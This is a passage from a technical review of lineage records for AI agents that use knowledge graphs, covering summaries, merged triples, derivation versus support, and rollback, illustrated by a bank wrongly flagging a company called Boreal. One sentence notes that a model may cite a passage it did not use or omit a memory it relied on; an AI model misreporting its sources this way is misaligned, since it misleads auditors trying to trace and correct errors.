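All these methods assume that the lineage record is complete. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do and shares several authors with MAP-Graph. It explains that evidence can pass through paraphrases, summaries, memory compression and other agents before it affects an answer. Searching for matching text can't then replace a lineage record.

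Summaries are hard to correct even when the system records their inputs. GraphRAG might summarize 100 edges at once. If the lineage record lists all 100, withdrawing any one of them casts doubt on the whole summary, and the system has to rewrite it. By the earlier estimate, about 48% of such summaries have a false input, so correcting every error could mean rewriting nearly half of them. If the record lists no inputs, the false claim stays in the summary. *Always-On Agents* warns that a summary can score well on recall while dropping the sources that a later audit or correction would need.

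Merging can make withdrawal remove too much or too little. Suppose two newspapers independently report a true fact, and the system merges the duplicate triples but keeps only the first source. If the bank later revokes that source, it loses a fact that the second newspaper still supports. Merged entities are even harder to handle, because separating the two women named Anna Keller again requires information about which edges belonged to which original node, and the merged node alone doesn't contain it.

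The survey by Wang and colleagues also distinguishes two relations that many lineage records combine. A fact derives from a source if an agent produced it by transforming the source's content. The source supports the fact only if its content justifies the fact. The Boreal triple derives from the news item, but the item doesn't support it. The triple is false even though its lineage is complete and accurate. The lineage gives no reason to doubt the triple, but someone who already doubts it can use the lineage to find everything that depends on it.

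The links in a record also vary in reliability. Software can log which triples a query returned, but their effect on the agent's conclusion has to be inferred, and testing that inference requires a comparison run. The agent's own account is the weakest evidence, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or rely on a memory it never mentions. A system that withdraws entries automatically should distinguish between these kinds of links.

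### Effects outside the graph

Withdrawing a false fact from the graph cannot recall a report that someone has already read. If the bank cut Boreal's credit line because of the supposed breach, it can restore the line, but Boreal may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate in the meantime. *Always-On Agents* separates three kinds of rollback: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Of the 435 works it covers, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 offer any kind of rollback. Rollback of outside effects is the rarest kind, and some of those effects cannot be undone.

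There is also little evidence about how well repairs work. None of the 25 entries in Wang and colleagues' benchmark catalogue scores whether a system can use its records to repair the damage after an error. A bank could at least prepare by recording which graph entries each decision relied on. When an employee withdraws the ownership triple, the system could then list the reports to correct and the customers to contact.
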